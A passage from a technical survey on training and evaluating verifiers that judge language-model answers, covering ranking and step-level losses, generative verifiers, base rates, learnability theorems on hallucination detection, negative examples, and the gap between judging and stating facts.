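where $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse. Training pushes the first score up and the second down. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 nats. If the better answer leads by 2 points it is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points it is 2.13.

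Adding 100 to every score would leave a pairwise ranking loss unchanged, so the scores have no fixed zero. A verifier trained this way may rank one date above another without indicating whether either is correct, and if a generator produces eight wrong dates, one of them still ranks first. To decide when the system should abstain, a developer has to calibrate a threshold on separate answers labelled for correctness. The pairs also often come from people choosing the answer they prefer, so the verifier learns their preferences, which depend only partly on accuracy.

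Pairs can also come from an answer key. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had ten models each answer 32,000 maths problems once, and used a program to compare the final answers with the key. Their loss compares every correct answer to a problem with every incorrect one, so three correct answers and seven incorrect ones give 21 comparisons. They discarded problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, since those give no pairs, although binary cross-entropy could have used them. They also added a small penalty on large scores to keep the scores centred near zero.

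### Labels for steps and claims

One label for a whole answer doesn't show where the answer goes wrong. If a biography gets Moss's birthday wrong and her profession right, a label of "incorrect" lowers the score of the whole text, including the true statements. An answer key labels a solution "correct" if its result is right, even when the reasoning is bad, as with the model that placed Everest in Arizona before naming it correctly.

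Step-level training gives each step its own label. In the formal definition in *Verify to Amplify* (2026), the verifier reads the problem and the first step and returns yes or no, then reads the problem and the first two steps, and so on to the end. Its loss can simply be binary cross-entropy added up over the steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c_t\log r_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-r_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the score after step $t$ and $c_t$ is that step's label. For factual prose, the same formula works with claims in place of steps.

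A step's label can record whether the step is correct or whether continuing from it is likely to succeed. These can differ, because a correct step may not help solve the problem, and a generator may retract a false step and still finish with the right answer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) trains separate models for the two judgments, using data built from PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions with labelled steps. Step labels take more work to produce than answer labels, because a ten-step solution needs ten judgments and an answer key covers only the final answer.

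### Training a generator or a verifier on the same problems

In an early paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI compared the two kinds of training directly. They hired people to write 8,500 grade-school maths problems with worked solutions, a set known as GSM8K. Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They used about 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing.

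For the baseline, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the written solutions for 20 passes with cross-entropy loss, and let each model give one answer per test problem. For the verifier method, they fine-tuned a generator for only two passes, because longer training made its solutions too similar. They then sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels for one pass. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions per problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

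With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues say this gain is equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. OpenAI's summary reported that the system solved 55 percent of the problems, nearly twice as many as fine-tuned GPT-3, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 percent. With small training sets, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues believe that it memorised the right final answers before it learned anything general about sound reasoning.

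The two procedures differ in training data and number of attempts as well as in loss. The verifier learned from up to 750,000 labelled solutions, while the baseline learned from the 7,500 human-written ones. The verifier's system also made 100 attempts at each test problem, while the baseline made one. The result therefore shows that sampling and checking worked much better than fine-tuning alone, but not how much of the gain came from the verifier's objective.

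Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to minimize the squared difference between score and label, and found that using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference. Both losses are lowest on average when the score equals the true probability of being correct. Training the verifier on next-token prediction at the same time helped. The verifier was a language model with two added parameters, which shifted and scaled the output for one special token.

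Cobbe and colleagues also compared a verifier that scores a solution once, at the end, with one that gives a score after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but eventually performed better. Every token in a solution had the same label, based on whether the final answer was correct, so the labels did not assess individual steps. Labelling every token still seems to have discouraged the verifier from memorising answers. In one example the researchers chose, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that was labelled "correct" but had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

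A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the verifier may often have relied on coarse signs of a bad solution rather than checking each solution closely.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes growing interest in verifiers that write out their judgments. It traces their training from fine-tuning on examples to learning from preference pairs and, more recently, to reinforcement learning. Verifiers that only return a number remain in use because they take little compute.

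### Verifiers that write a verdict

A generative verifier gives its verdict as text. In the simplest version, Zhang and colleagues show the model a problem and a solution, ask "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and train it to predict the right next token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log q_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\log q_\theta(\text{No} \mid x, y) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

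This is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, applied to one token. If the model gives all its probability to "Yes" and "No", then "No" has probability $1 - q_\theta(\text{Yes})$, and the formula becomes binary cross-entropy. The verifier differs from a pretrained generator in the token it learns to predict. The generator's target is whatever somebody wrote, true or false, while the verifier's target is a verdict that somebody has checked, so a wrong solution appears only as something to reject.

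Despite its name, a generative verifier is a discriminative model in the older sense that Ng and Jordan used, because it learns only the probability of a label given a text.

In the fuller version, the verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict. To get examples of such reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, grade solutions step by step with a correct solution for reference. They kept only the gradings that ended in the right verdict, and removed the correct solution before training the verifier on them. At test time, the verifier writes 32 gradings of a solution, and the solution's score is the average probability of "Yes" across them.

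One example is a math problem about how much a man saves by replacing a $60 cable package with three $10 streaming services, two of which are 20 percent off when bought together. The correct answer is $34, but the solution being checked counted only one of the two discounted services, for $8 instead of $16, and gave $42. A discriminative verifier, which outputs only a score, gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier, which also writes out its reasoning, found the missing service and gave the solution 0.0015. Its reasoning isn't always sound, though. In another example, it correctly rejected a solution, but one of its two objections was to a correct step.

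A 9-billion-parameter verifier choosing among 16 solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. It also raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems harder than those it had trained on, from 28 to 44.6 percent. The table compares it with a discriminative verifier on other mathematics tests, with each choosing among 32 solutions. Both had trained only on grade-school problems.

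| Test | One answer, no verifier | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a trained verifier at all. Written reasoning adds another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder tests. Without written reasoning, the generative verifier did about as well as the discriminative one or slightly better, as expected if their losses are nearly the same.

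Reasoning also takes a lot of computing. A verifier that grades each of 32 solutions 32 times writes 1,024 texts per problem. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) objected in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that earlier comparisons had ignored this. They compared generative verifiers with a majority vote, in which the model answers many times and the most common answer wins. In their main experiment, the verifier needed 8 times as much computing to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8 percent.

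A discriminative verifier avoids most of this computation. Montgomery and colleagues found that scoring 32 solutions with theirs took 2 percent of the computing needed to write them, while generating one written check per solution took over 50 percent more computing than writing the solutions. Their discriminative verifier reliably beat a majority vote only when they combined it with the vote, and generative verification performed better once the computing budget was large enough.

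Longer reasoning can still help when the judgments are hard. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test in which verifiers judge each step of difficult maths solutions, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 with little reasoning and 74.6 with a lot. Giving a verifier more time on each step worked better than collecting several quick judgments.

The order of reasoning and verdict also matters. In *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, Gong and Chen (2026) studied a verifier that lists the passages in a coding assistant's report that the supplied evidence doesn't support. An empty list means it found no fault, so the verifier settles its verdict when it opens the list, before it quotes anything. Stopping it at that point cut running time by 85 percent, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The quotations help a person find the fault, but they can't improve the verdict because the verifier writes them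 afterward.

### A generator's own probabilities as a verifier

A generator assigns a probability to every text, so it might seem to be a verifier already. But its raw probability also reflects wording, which accounted for 4.53 nats of the loss on the sentence about Moss. Direct preference optimization, a common method of post-training, reduces this problem by comparing the trained model $q_\theta$ with the model $q_0$ from which it started:

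$$s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y \mid x)}{q_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. Training then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these scores. Raising an answer's score means raising its probability, so the same network learns to judge answers and to produce them.

Verifiers of this kind often rank answers less accurately than ones with a scoring head. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that these verifiers can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them, so having to learn both does not explain the gap. The score measures how much an answer's probability has changed, and a very improbable answer can become many times more probable and still be very improbable.

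In the birthday example, suppose the starting model gives each date a probability of 1/365, or 0.27 percent, and $\beta$ is 1. Training raises the right date's probability to 0.74 percent and barely changes the others. The right date now scores 1 point higher than every wrong one, so the model ranks every pair correctly. But a date sampled from the same model would still be wrong 99.3 percent of the time. In general, Razin and colleagues show that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ even if its total probability of giving a right answer grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

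Software could score all 365 dates and pick the best, but it can't do this when there are too many candidates. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the theorem on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. The model ranked 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly using its own probabilities, slightly more than the 98.0 percent for a version with a scoring head, but it generated no valid routes, even for networks in its training data.

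Their explanation is that the weaker verifiers depend too much on exact words. A scoring head reads the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises one answer's score tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases too. A generator's probabilities, however, belong to particular tokens, which compete with one another. Raising the probability of "4 October" can lower that of "October 4", although both give the same date.

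Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of verifier to prefer agreement. Both ranked every original pair correctly. When the researchers reworded the replies, the verifiers with a scoring head still ranked every pair correctly, but those that used their own probabilities were right only about 2 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so training had taught these verifiers to prefer replies that disagreed when the wording was new.

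The results on realistic data are more mixed. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scoring head | Own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
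| Maths | similar answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | maths answers from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scoring head did better than the model's own probabilities when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the probabilities did as well or better, in one case by 10 points. Razin and colleagues say other factors must explain this and leave them to future research. They also found that verifiers that answer "Yes" or "No" behave like those with a scoring head, as one would expect, since the verdict is the same word however the answer is phrased.

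### When errors are rare

A verifier that does well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose that 10 percent of a generator's claims are false, and that a verifier flags 80 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are false, and the verifier flags 80 of them and accepts 20. It also flags 90 of the 900 true claims and accepts 810. So 80 of its 170 flags (47 percent) are correct, and 20 of the 830 claims it accepts (2.4 percent) are false.

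So the verifier cuts the share of false claims from 10 to 2.4 percent, but a person who checks its flags will find that more than half of them are mistaken. If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are false, $a$ the share of false claims flagged and $b$ the share of true claims flagged, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

The table keeps the same verifier and changes only the generator's error rate.

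| Claims that are false | Flags that are right | Accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |

The more accurate the generator, the less a flag means.

Gong and Chen's results are close to this example. In a test on 2,015 reports, their verifier flagged 78 percent of those that contained an unsupported statement (788 of 1,014) and 9 percent of those that didn't (87 of 1,001). Ninety percent of its flags were correct, but about half the reports in the test contained an unsupported statement. If only a tenth had, and the verifier had flagged reports at the same rates, about 50 percent of its flags would have been correct.

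The mix of correct and incorrect answers in the training data also affects a verifier's scores. Zhang and colleagues, like many developers, train on equal numbers of each. Even scores that are well calibrated for that mix are too low for text in which 90 percent of claims are true. Bayes' rule corrects this by multiplying the odds that a claim is true by 9, so a score of 0.5 means a 90 percent chance of being true, and a score of 0.1 means an even chance. A developer who wants to flag only claims that are more likely false than true should therefore flag those that score below 0.1.

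These calculations treat the verifier's detection rates as fixed, but those rates depend on which model's errors it is checking. On *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest for every verifier to catch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest.

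## Why verifiers need examples of errors

Unlike generators in pretraining, verifiers usually learn from texts labelled as wrong as well as from correct ones. Someone has to supply the wrong texts, because a branch of learning theory dating from the 1960s suggests that even a large collection of true statements is often not enough to train a verifier.

### Learning from correct examples alone

In 1967, E. Mark Gold described language learning as a game in which a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements about some subject. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the learner knows, which may be infinitely long. The opponent then shows the learner the strings in that language one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After every example, the learner names a language from the list. It wins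 if its answer is right from some point onward, which Gold called identification in the limit. The learner never sees a string from outside the language, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

Some simple lists make the game unwinnable. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each whole number $n$, the set of integers from $-n$ upward. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "the integers from 0 upward", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner names "the integers from −1 upward", then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner gives infinitely many wrong answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the same argument for a larger family of number sets in *Language Generation in the Limit*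 (2024). Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which lists a learner can win on, and they include few interesting ones.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turned this into a game about checking a language model. Each language on the list is now a possible world, the set of statements true in it. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can also test whether the model can produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on whether the model can produce anything false. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can win on exactly the lists that allow identification.

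For example, suppose a model can produce every integer. If the true set is the integers from 0 upward, the model makes errors, so the detector must eventually report errors as the opponent lists 0, 1, 2, …. The opponent then adds −1 and continues upward until the next report, then adds −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the model makes no errors, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often.

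The general proof works in both directions. A learner that can identify the true world can detect errors by checking the model's possible outputs against it. Conversely, a learner with an error detector can identify the true world from a list of candidates by running the detector on each one as if it were a model. The detector rules out candidates that contain falsehoods, and each true statement that appears rules out the candidates that lack it. The first candidate left on the list is the true world.

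The difficulty comes from candidate worlds that contain all the truths plus some falsehoods, because no true statement can rule them out. It disappears when each true statement excludes the alternatives. If every candidate world gives each person exactly one birthday, no world contains another, and the learner can succeed by naming the first candidate that fits every statement so far. "Ada Moss was born on 4 October" rules out 364 other dates without anyone listing them. A person's publications are different because one real article doesn't exclude another, so true examples alone may never expose an invented article.

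Karbasi and colleagues give another list for which they say detection is impossible: the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. This is a mistake, because the smallest number in the true set must eventually appear, and that number identifies the set.

### What labelled errors add

In a second version of the game, the opponent shows every possible statement, true and false, each with a correct label. A detector can now win on every list by reporting errors whenever the model can produce a statement that has already appeared with the label "false". It never raises a false alarm, and it eventually catches any model that can produce a falsehood, because that falsehood must appear on the list. The published proof also treats a true statement that the model can't produce as a sign of errors. This would flag a model that is incomplete but makes no errors, but the theorem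 holds without that step.

This detector is only a lookup table, so it learns nothing general from the labels. It wins because the opponent must eventually label every error the model could make. The theorem therefore shows that labelled errors supply information that correct examples lack, but not that a practical number of them would be enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it could work if some labels were wrong. Unlike a verifier, which judges one text at a time, their detector judges a model as a whole.

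### Avoiding errors by saying less

A generator can succeed in Gold's game where a detector can't, because it only has to produce new members of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can do this for every list of candidate languages. Suppose the candidates are arithmetic progressions and the examples so far include 10 and 16. The true set might contain all the integers, all the even numbers or only every sixth number. All of these sets contain 22, 28 and 34, so the generator can safely produce those numbers without ever identifying the true set.

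For lists with less structure, their algorithm checks the first $t$ candidates after seeing $t$ examples. It keeps a candidate only if it fits the examples and is contained in every earlier candidate that fits. The kept candidates are therefore nested, and the algorithm generates a new string from the smallest one. Eventually, the true language is always among the kept candidates. From then on, the smallest candidate is either the true language or a subset of it, so every new string is valid.

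However, the smallest set may keep shrinking as examples come in, so the generator may draw on an ever narrower part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that some loss of range is unavoidable. They considered a generator whose possible outputs eventually match the language exactly. If a list doesn't allow identification, no generator that works token by token can achieve this. One can test whether such a generator is able to produce a given string, so an exact match would show which strings lie outside the language, and that would be enough to identify the language. Later work extended the result to generators of any kind, under a slightly different condition on the list.

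Pretraining tends to favour coverage because forward KL penalises omissions more heavily than fabrications. With labelled errors, a generator doesn't have to sacrifice coverage to avoid fabrications. Gold showed that a learner can identify any language on any list if it sees labelled strings from both inside and outside the language, and Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to build a generator that covers the whole language without errors. They take it as theoretical support for post-training on human feedback, which can show a model what to avoid. Kleinberg and Wei later showed that, without such labels, a generator can still stop making errors while covering half of the language, as measured by density, but that no algorithm can guarantee more.

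A generator might also get its labels from a verifier. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an ideal case in which a generator of formal mathematics has a perfect proof checker. It divides the generator's output into false statements, valuable theorems and trivia, such as an elaborate formula that simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2. With the checker, a generator can output every valid statement it hasn't yet seen, which covers all the valuable theorems and includes nothing false. Without a checker, for some lists, no generator can both cover all the valuable theorems and avoid false statements.

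But the checker accepts trivia and deep theorems alike, so it can't help the generator tell them apart. Li and colleagues constructed a family of examples in which limiting trivia also limits how many valuable theorems the generator can guarantee to cover. If the literature records 40 percent of the valuable theorems, a generator that outputs only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee covering at most 20 percent of them. If it may output infinitely many, even as a vanishing share of the total, the limit rises to 80 percent. The checker is perfect because mathematical proofs follow fixed rules, but there are no such rules for verifying a fact like Ada Moss's birthday.

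### From the game to real models

These theorems give little information about how often a real model errs or how many of its errors a real verifier would catch. Under their definition, a model is faulty if it can produce a single false statement, however rarely. Ordinary language models give every text some probability, so nearly all of them are known to be faulty in this sense without using a detector. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a looser standard, under which a detector would flag only models whose errors are sufficiently common.

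The impossibility results also apply only when there are infinitely many candidate worlds, since a learner can always identify the true one in the limit from a finite list. In other respects, practice is harder than the game, because real training text contains falsehoods, labels can be wrong, and developers can't wait forever for an example to appear.

Pretraining text also includes negative examples. People write corrections, fact-checks and lists of common myths, so a corpus contains many statements labeled as false. A verifier built on a pretrained model starts with whatever the model learned from them.

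### Where the wrong examples come from

The most direct way to get examples of errors is to have people read a model's answers and mark the mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues cite Niu and colleagues, who improved detection by fine-tuning models on carefully annotated answers. These labels cover the errors that models actually make, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

Altering correct sentences is a cheaper way to get examples of errors than paying people to label them. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues introduced FactCC, a verifier for news summaries, which they trained on sentences from news articles. A program swapped a name, number, date or pronoun in a sentence, or changed whether it was negated, and labelled the result inconsistent with the article. This produces many examples, but only of errors the program was written to make. In 2021, Goyal and Durrett found that simple artificial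 errors didn't resemble those of summarisers that reworded their sources heavily, and that detailed human labels were better for training.

Tang, Laban and Durrett trained MiniCheck, a verifier published in 2024, on harder artificial examples. In one of its two procedures, GPT-4 writes a document that supports a claim only when two of its sentences are combined. Removing one of those sentences leaves a document that looks just as relevant but no longer supports the claim, so matching words isn't enough to spot the difference. MiniCheck's best version had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost.

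Developers can also collect a generator's own mistakes, as Cobbe and colleagues did with maths problems. These are the errors the verifier will need to detect in use. Collecting them requires an answer key or a reliable judge, and the examples may become less useful when the generator changes.

The source of wrong answers matters because a verifier learns only what it needs to separate its training examples. If every wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" is like "Banana", the rule "accept any city" makes no mistakes in training, and the verifier will accept "London". Once the verifier has learned to reject answers like "Banana", training on more of them has almost no effect, because under binary cross-entropy a wrong answer that scores 0.001 changes the verifier's output 600 times less than one that scores 0.6.

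Testing on easy errors also overstates a verifier's accuracy. A verifier that has learned only that Moss was born in autumn accepts 25 percent of random wrong dates. If the generator has also learned the season and produces only autumn dates, the verifier accepts all of its errors. However, plausible errors are harder to label. A film can belong to two genres, for example, so an answer that differs from the reference may still be right.

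### A claim verifier trained on its own mistakes

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to check long answers. Their verifier splits an answer into claims, groups those about the same subject and states its confidence in each claim. If its confidence in every claim in a group is high, it judges the group directly. Otherwise, it searches for evidence and writes a short note on what it finds. It then labels each claim supported or unsupported.

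The first stage of training used 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels. The trained verifier doesn't have these labels when it checks claims. The examples contain 19,334 verdicts, 29.6 percent of them "unsupported". For an optional second stage, the researchers looked for cases in which the verifier had found enough evidence but still reached the wrong verdict. They corrected only the verdict, which gave 794 pairs of a wrong and a right version. About half the pairs corrected false acceptances and half false rejections, so the verifier couldn't improve just by rejecting more claims.

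The table gives results after the first stage. A false acceptance is an unsupported claim that the verifier labelled supported. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, averaged over the two labels, and higher is better. VeriFastScore refers to both an earlier trained verifier and a test from the same source as EAVer's training data. People labelled the claims in the other test, FaStFact-Bench.

| Verifier | False acceptance, VeriFastScore test | False acceptance, FaStFact-Bench | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore test | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench |
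|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training or search | 89.2% | 89.7% | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 68.8% | 42.1% | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| SAFE | 64.0% | 65.6% | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| VeriFastScore verifier | 38.3% | 36.3% | 70.6 | 65.0 |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 35.9% | 73.4 | 74.1 |

Without extra training, Qwen3-8B accepted 89 percent of unsupported claims. EAVer still accepted about 40 percent, and the drop can't be credited to the training examples alone, because the original model couldn't search. On the VeriFastScore test, the older verifier accepted slightly fewer unsupported claims than EAVer. EAVer's main advantages were a higher overall score and far fewer searches, an average of 3.1 per answer compared with 15.6. The scores cover only claims the verifier extracted, so an unsupported claim it missed doesn't count as a false acceptance.

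The second stage isolates the effect of learning from mistakes more cleanly, because the two versions in each pair differ only in their verdicts. On the VeriFastScore test, it lowered the false acceptance rate of an EAVer model built on Qwen2.5-7B from 38.5 to 34.2 percent, the largest drop among the three models Zheng and colleagues tested. The model's macro-F1 rose from 71.8 to 72.3.

### Giving generators negative examples

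Developers can also train generators on wrong answers. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty of $-\log(1-q_\theta(c))$ to the next-token loss for each token $c$ that the model should avoid. A verifier receives the same penalty for its score on a wrong answer. Welleck and colleagues used the method to reduce repetition by penalising words that had already appeared in the text, and a 2020 follow-up applied it to contradictions in dialogue.

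A negative example helps little when the model doesn't know a fact. If training shows the model that Moss was not born on 3 July, the model can only spread that date's probability over the other 364 dates, which raises its chance of being right from 1/365 to 1/364. One positive example would have supplied the answer. A negative example can help more when the model assigns much of the probability to a single wrong answer, such as "London".

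Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) target wrong answers of this kind in *PretrainRL*, arguing that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus contains "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model may learn to answer "red" for any brand. When they asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among its 50 candidate answers.

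The method collects the answers a model favours most often for each type of question, such as questions about capitals. It then builds five pairs for each training question, each containing the correct answer and a wrong one from the 20 most frequent. The loss combines direct preference optimization on these pairs with the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer. Despite its name, the method starts from models that have already finished pretraining.

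The table shows how accurately two Qwen3 models answered questions from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, and from a second set based on Wikidata.

| Further training | PopQA, 4B model | PopQA, 8B model | Wikidata, 4B model | Wikidata, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
| Preference loss only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 38.5% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 37.4% | 31.5% |
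| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 46.2% | 47.6% |

Adding the wrong answers raised accuracy by 8 to 16 points over next-token training on the correct answers alone. The preference loss by itself made both models worse on PopQA. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to rank a right answer above a wrong one without becoming likely to produce the right one.

The gains may reflect better memorisation of the training questions. Liu and colleagues describe no held-out questions and appear to have tested the models on the questions they used for training. A model that has learned about 13,000 answers more firmly won't necessarily make fewer errors about anything else. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy without counting abstentions separately, so the results don't show whether the models became better at declining questions they couldn't answer.

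Liu and colleagues also report that the 4B model scored 37.7 percent on PopQA when the wrong answers used in training were those it was most likely to give, but only 24.8 percent when they were the most popular answers in the dataset. This comparison may be unreliable, because the scores listed with it for the original models match those given elsewhere for a different dataset. If it is correct, it is good evidence for training on a model's own mistakes.

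The training also affected the 4B model's other abilities. Its score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 percent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 percent on GSM8K, but rose from 14.5 to 17.2 percent on MATH. Liu and colleagues describe this as no noticeable decline overall, which understates the drop on BBH.

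## Whether models check facts better than they state them

Developers can ask a generator whether a statement is true instead of training a separate verifier. If the generator's judgments are more accurate than its answers, it might catch some of its own errors. Some experiments on this generation–verification gap found that models judge facts far better than they state them, and others found no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which wrong answers the models had to reject and what evidence they could read.

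### Judging before answering

Real facts are hard to use in such experiments because nobody knows how often each one appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used a language model to phrase each fact in ten different ways, which produced 1,500 sentences. They then fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families.

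The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to produce each answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?"). All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could state them. At some points a model judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The gap between judging and stating shrank with more training, although it never closed in the smaller Phi model. The training loss did not reflect these changes, since it could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

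The models learned the new facts from next-token training alone, and no sentence labelled an answer right or wrong, so a verifier objective can't explain this gap. Earlier post-training had taught them how to respond to yes-or-no questions, but it can't have taught them anything about Hoibalbali. Next-token training on plain statements taught the models both to state the facts and to judge them, and judging took less exposure.

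However, the judging test was fairly easy. The wrong statements described in the paper's appendix pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model can reject that statement using what it has learned about malaria, and it can accept the right one just because the two invented names have appeared together. So the test doesn't show whether a half-trained model could distinguish Hoibalbali from another invented drug for the same disease.

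Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, the researchers rewrote every sentence about a fact to give a new answer and continued training. The models then stated the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It probably arises because answers to an open question share a fixed total of probability, so raising the new answer's probability lowers the old one's. Separate yes-or-no judgments aren't linked in this way, and the training text included no labelled negative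 example to show that the old answer was wrong.

Commercial models show a weaker form of the same pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a particular position in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, in a particular week. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten.

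### Scoring both abilities

To compare the two abilities, Davidson and colleagues define a score for each. Let $x$ be the subject of a question, $r$ the relation it asks about and $y^*$ the right answer. The score for stating facts is the average probability that the model $m$ gives the right answer:

$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\big[P_m(y^* \mid x, r)\big]$$

The score for judging them also depends on $\alpha$, the share of proposed answers that are wrong. If $\tilde y$ is a plausible wrong answer, then

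$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\,P_m(\text{yes} \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P_m(\text{no} \mid x, r, \tilde y)\big]$$

When half of the proposals are wrong, this is balanced accuracy. For other mixes, a corrected score subtracts what the better fixed verdict (always yes or always no) would earn:

$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

The researchers used these scores to test OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on questions about U.S. professional basketball games. For games from around 2013, the model stated the final score correctly 50 percent of the time. It accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time. The table shows how useful these judgments are for different mixes of proposals.

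| Proposed scores that are wrong | Accuracy of the model's judgments | Accuracy of the better fixed verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| 50% | 84% | 50% | +34 points |
| 90% | 87% | 90% | −3 points |

If only a tenth of the proposals are wrong, a user would make fewer mistakes by believing all of them than by consulting the model. Consulting the model is more accurate than either believing or rejecting every proposal only when between about 19 and 87 percent of them are wrong.

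Judging is most useful for settling a dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and the model judges each claim separately. If the two judgments are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70 percent of the time and only Bob's 2.4 percent of the time. It accepts both about 10 percent of the time and neither about 18 percent, so more than a quarter of disputes stay unresolved. When it accepts only one score, that score is right about 97 percent of the time.

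The researchers sampled 50 games per year, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of scores stated correctly runs from about 36 to 64 percent. They also made the wrong scores by shifting the right ones by 1 to 10 points, and these may be easier for a model to reject than wrong scores it would have produced itself.

### A weak generator with good evidence

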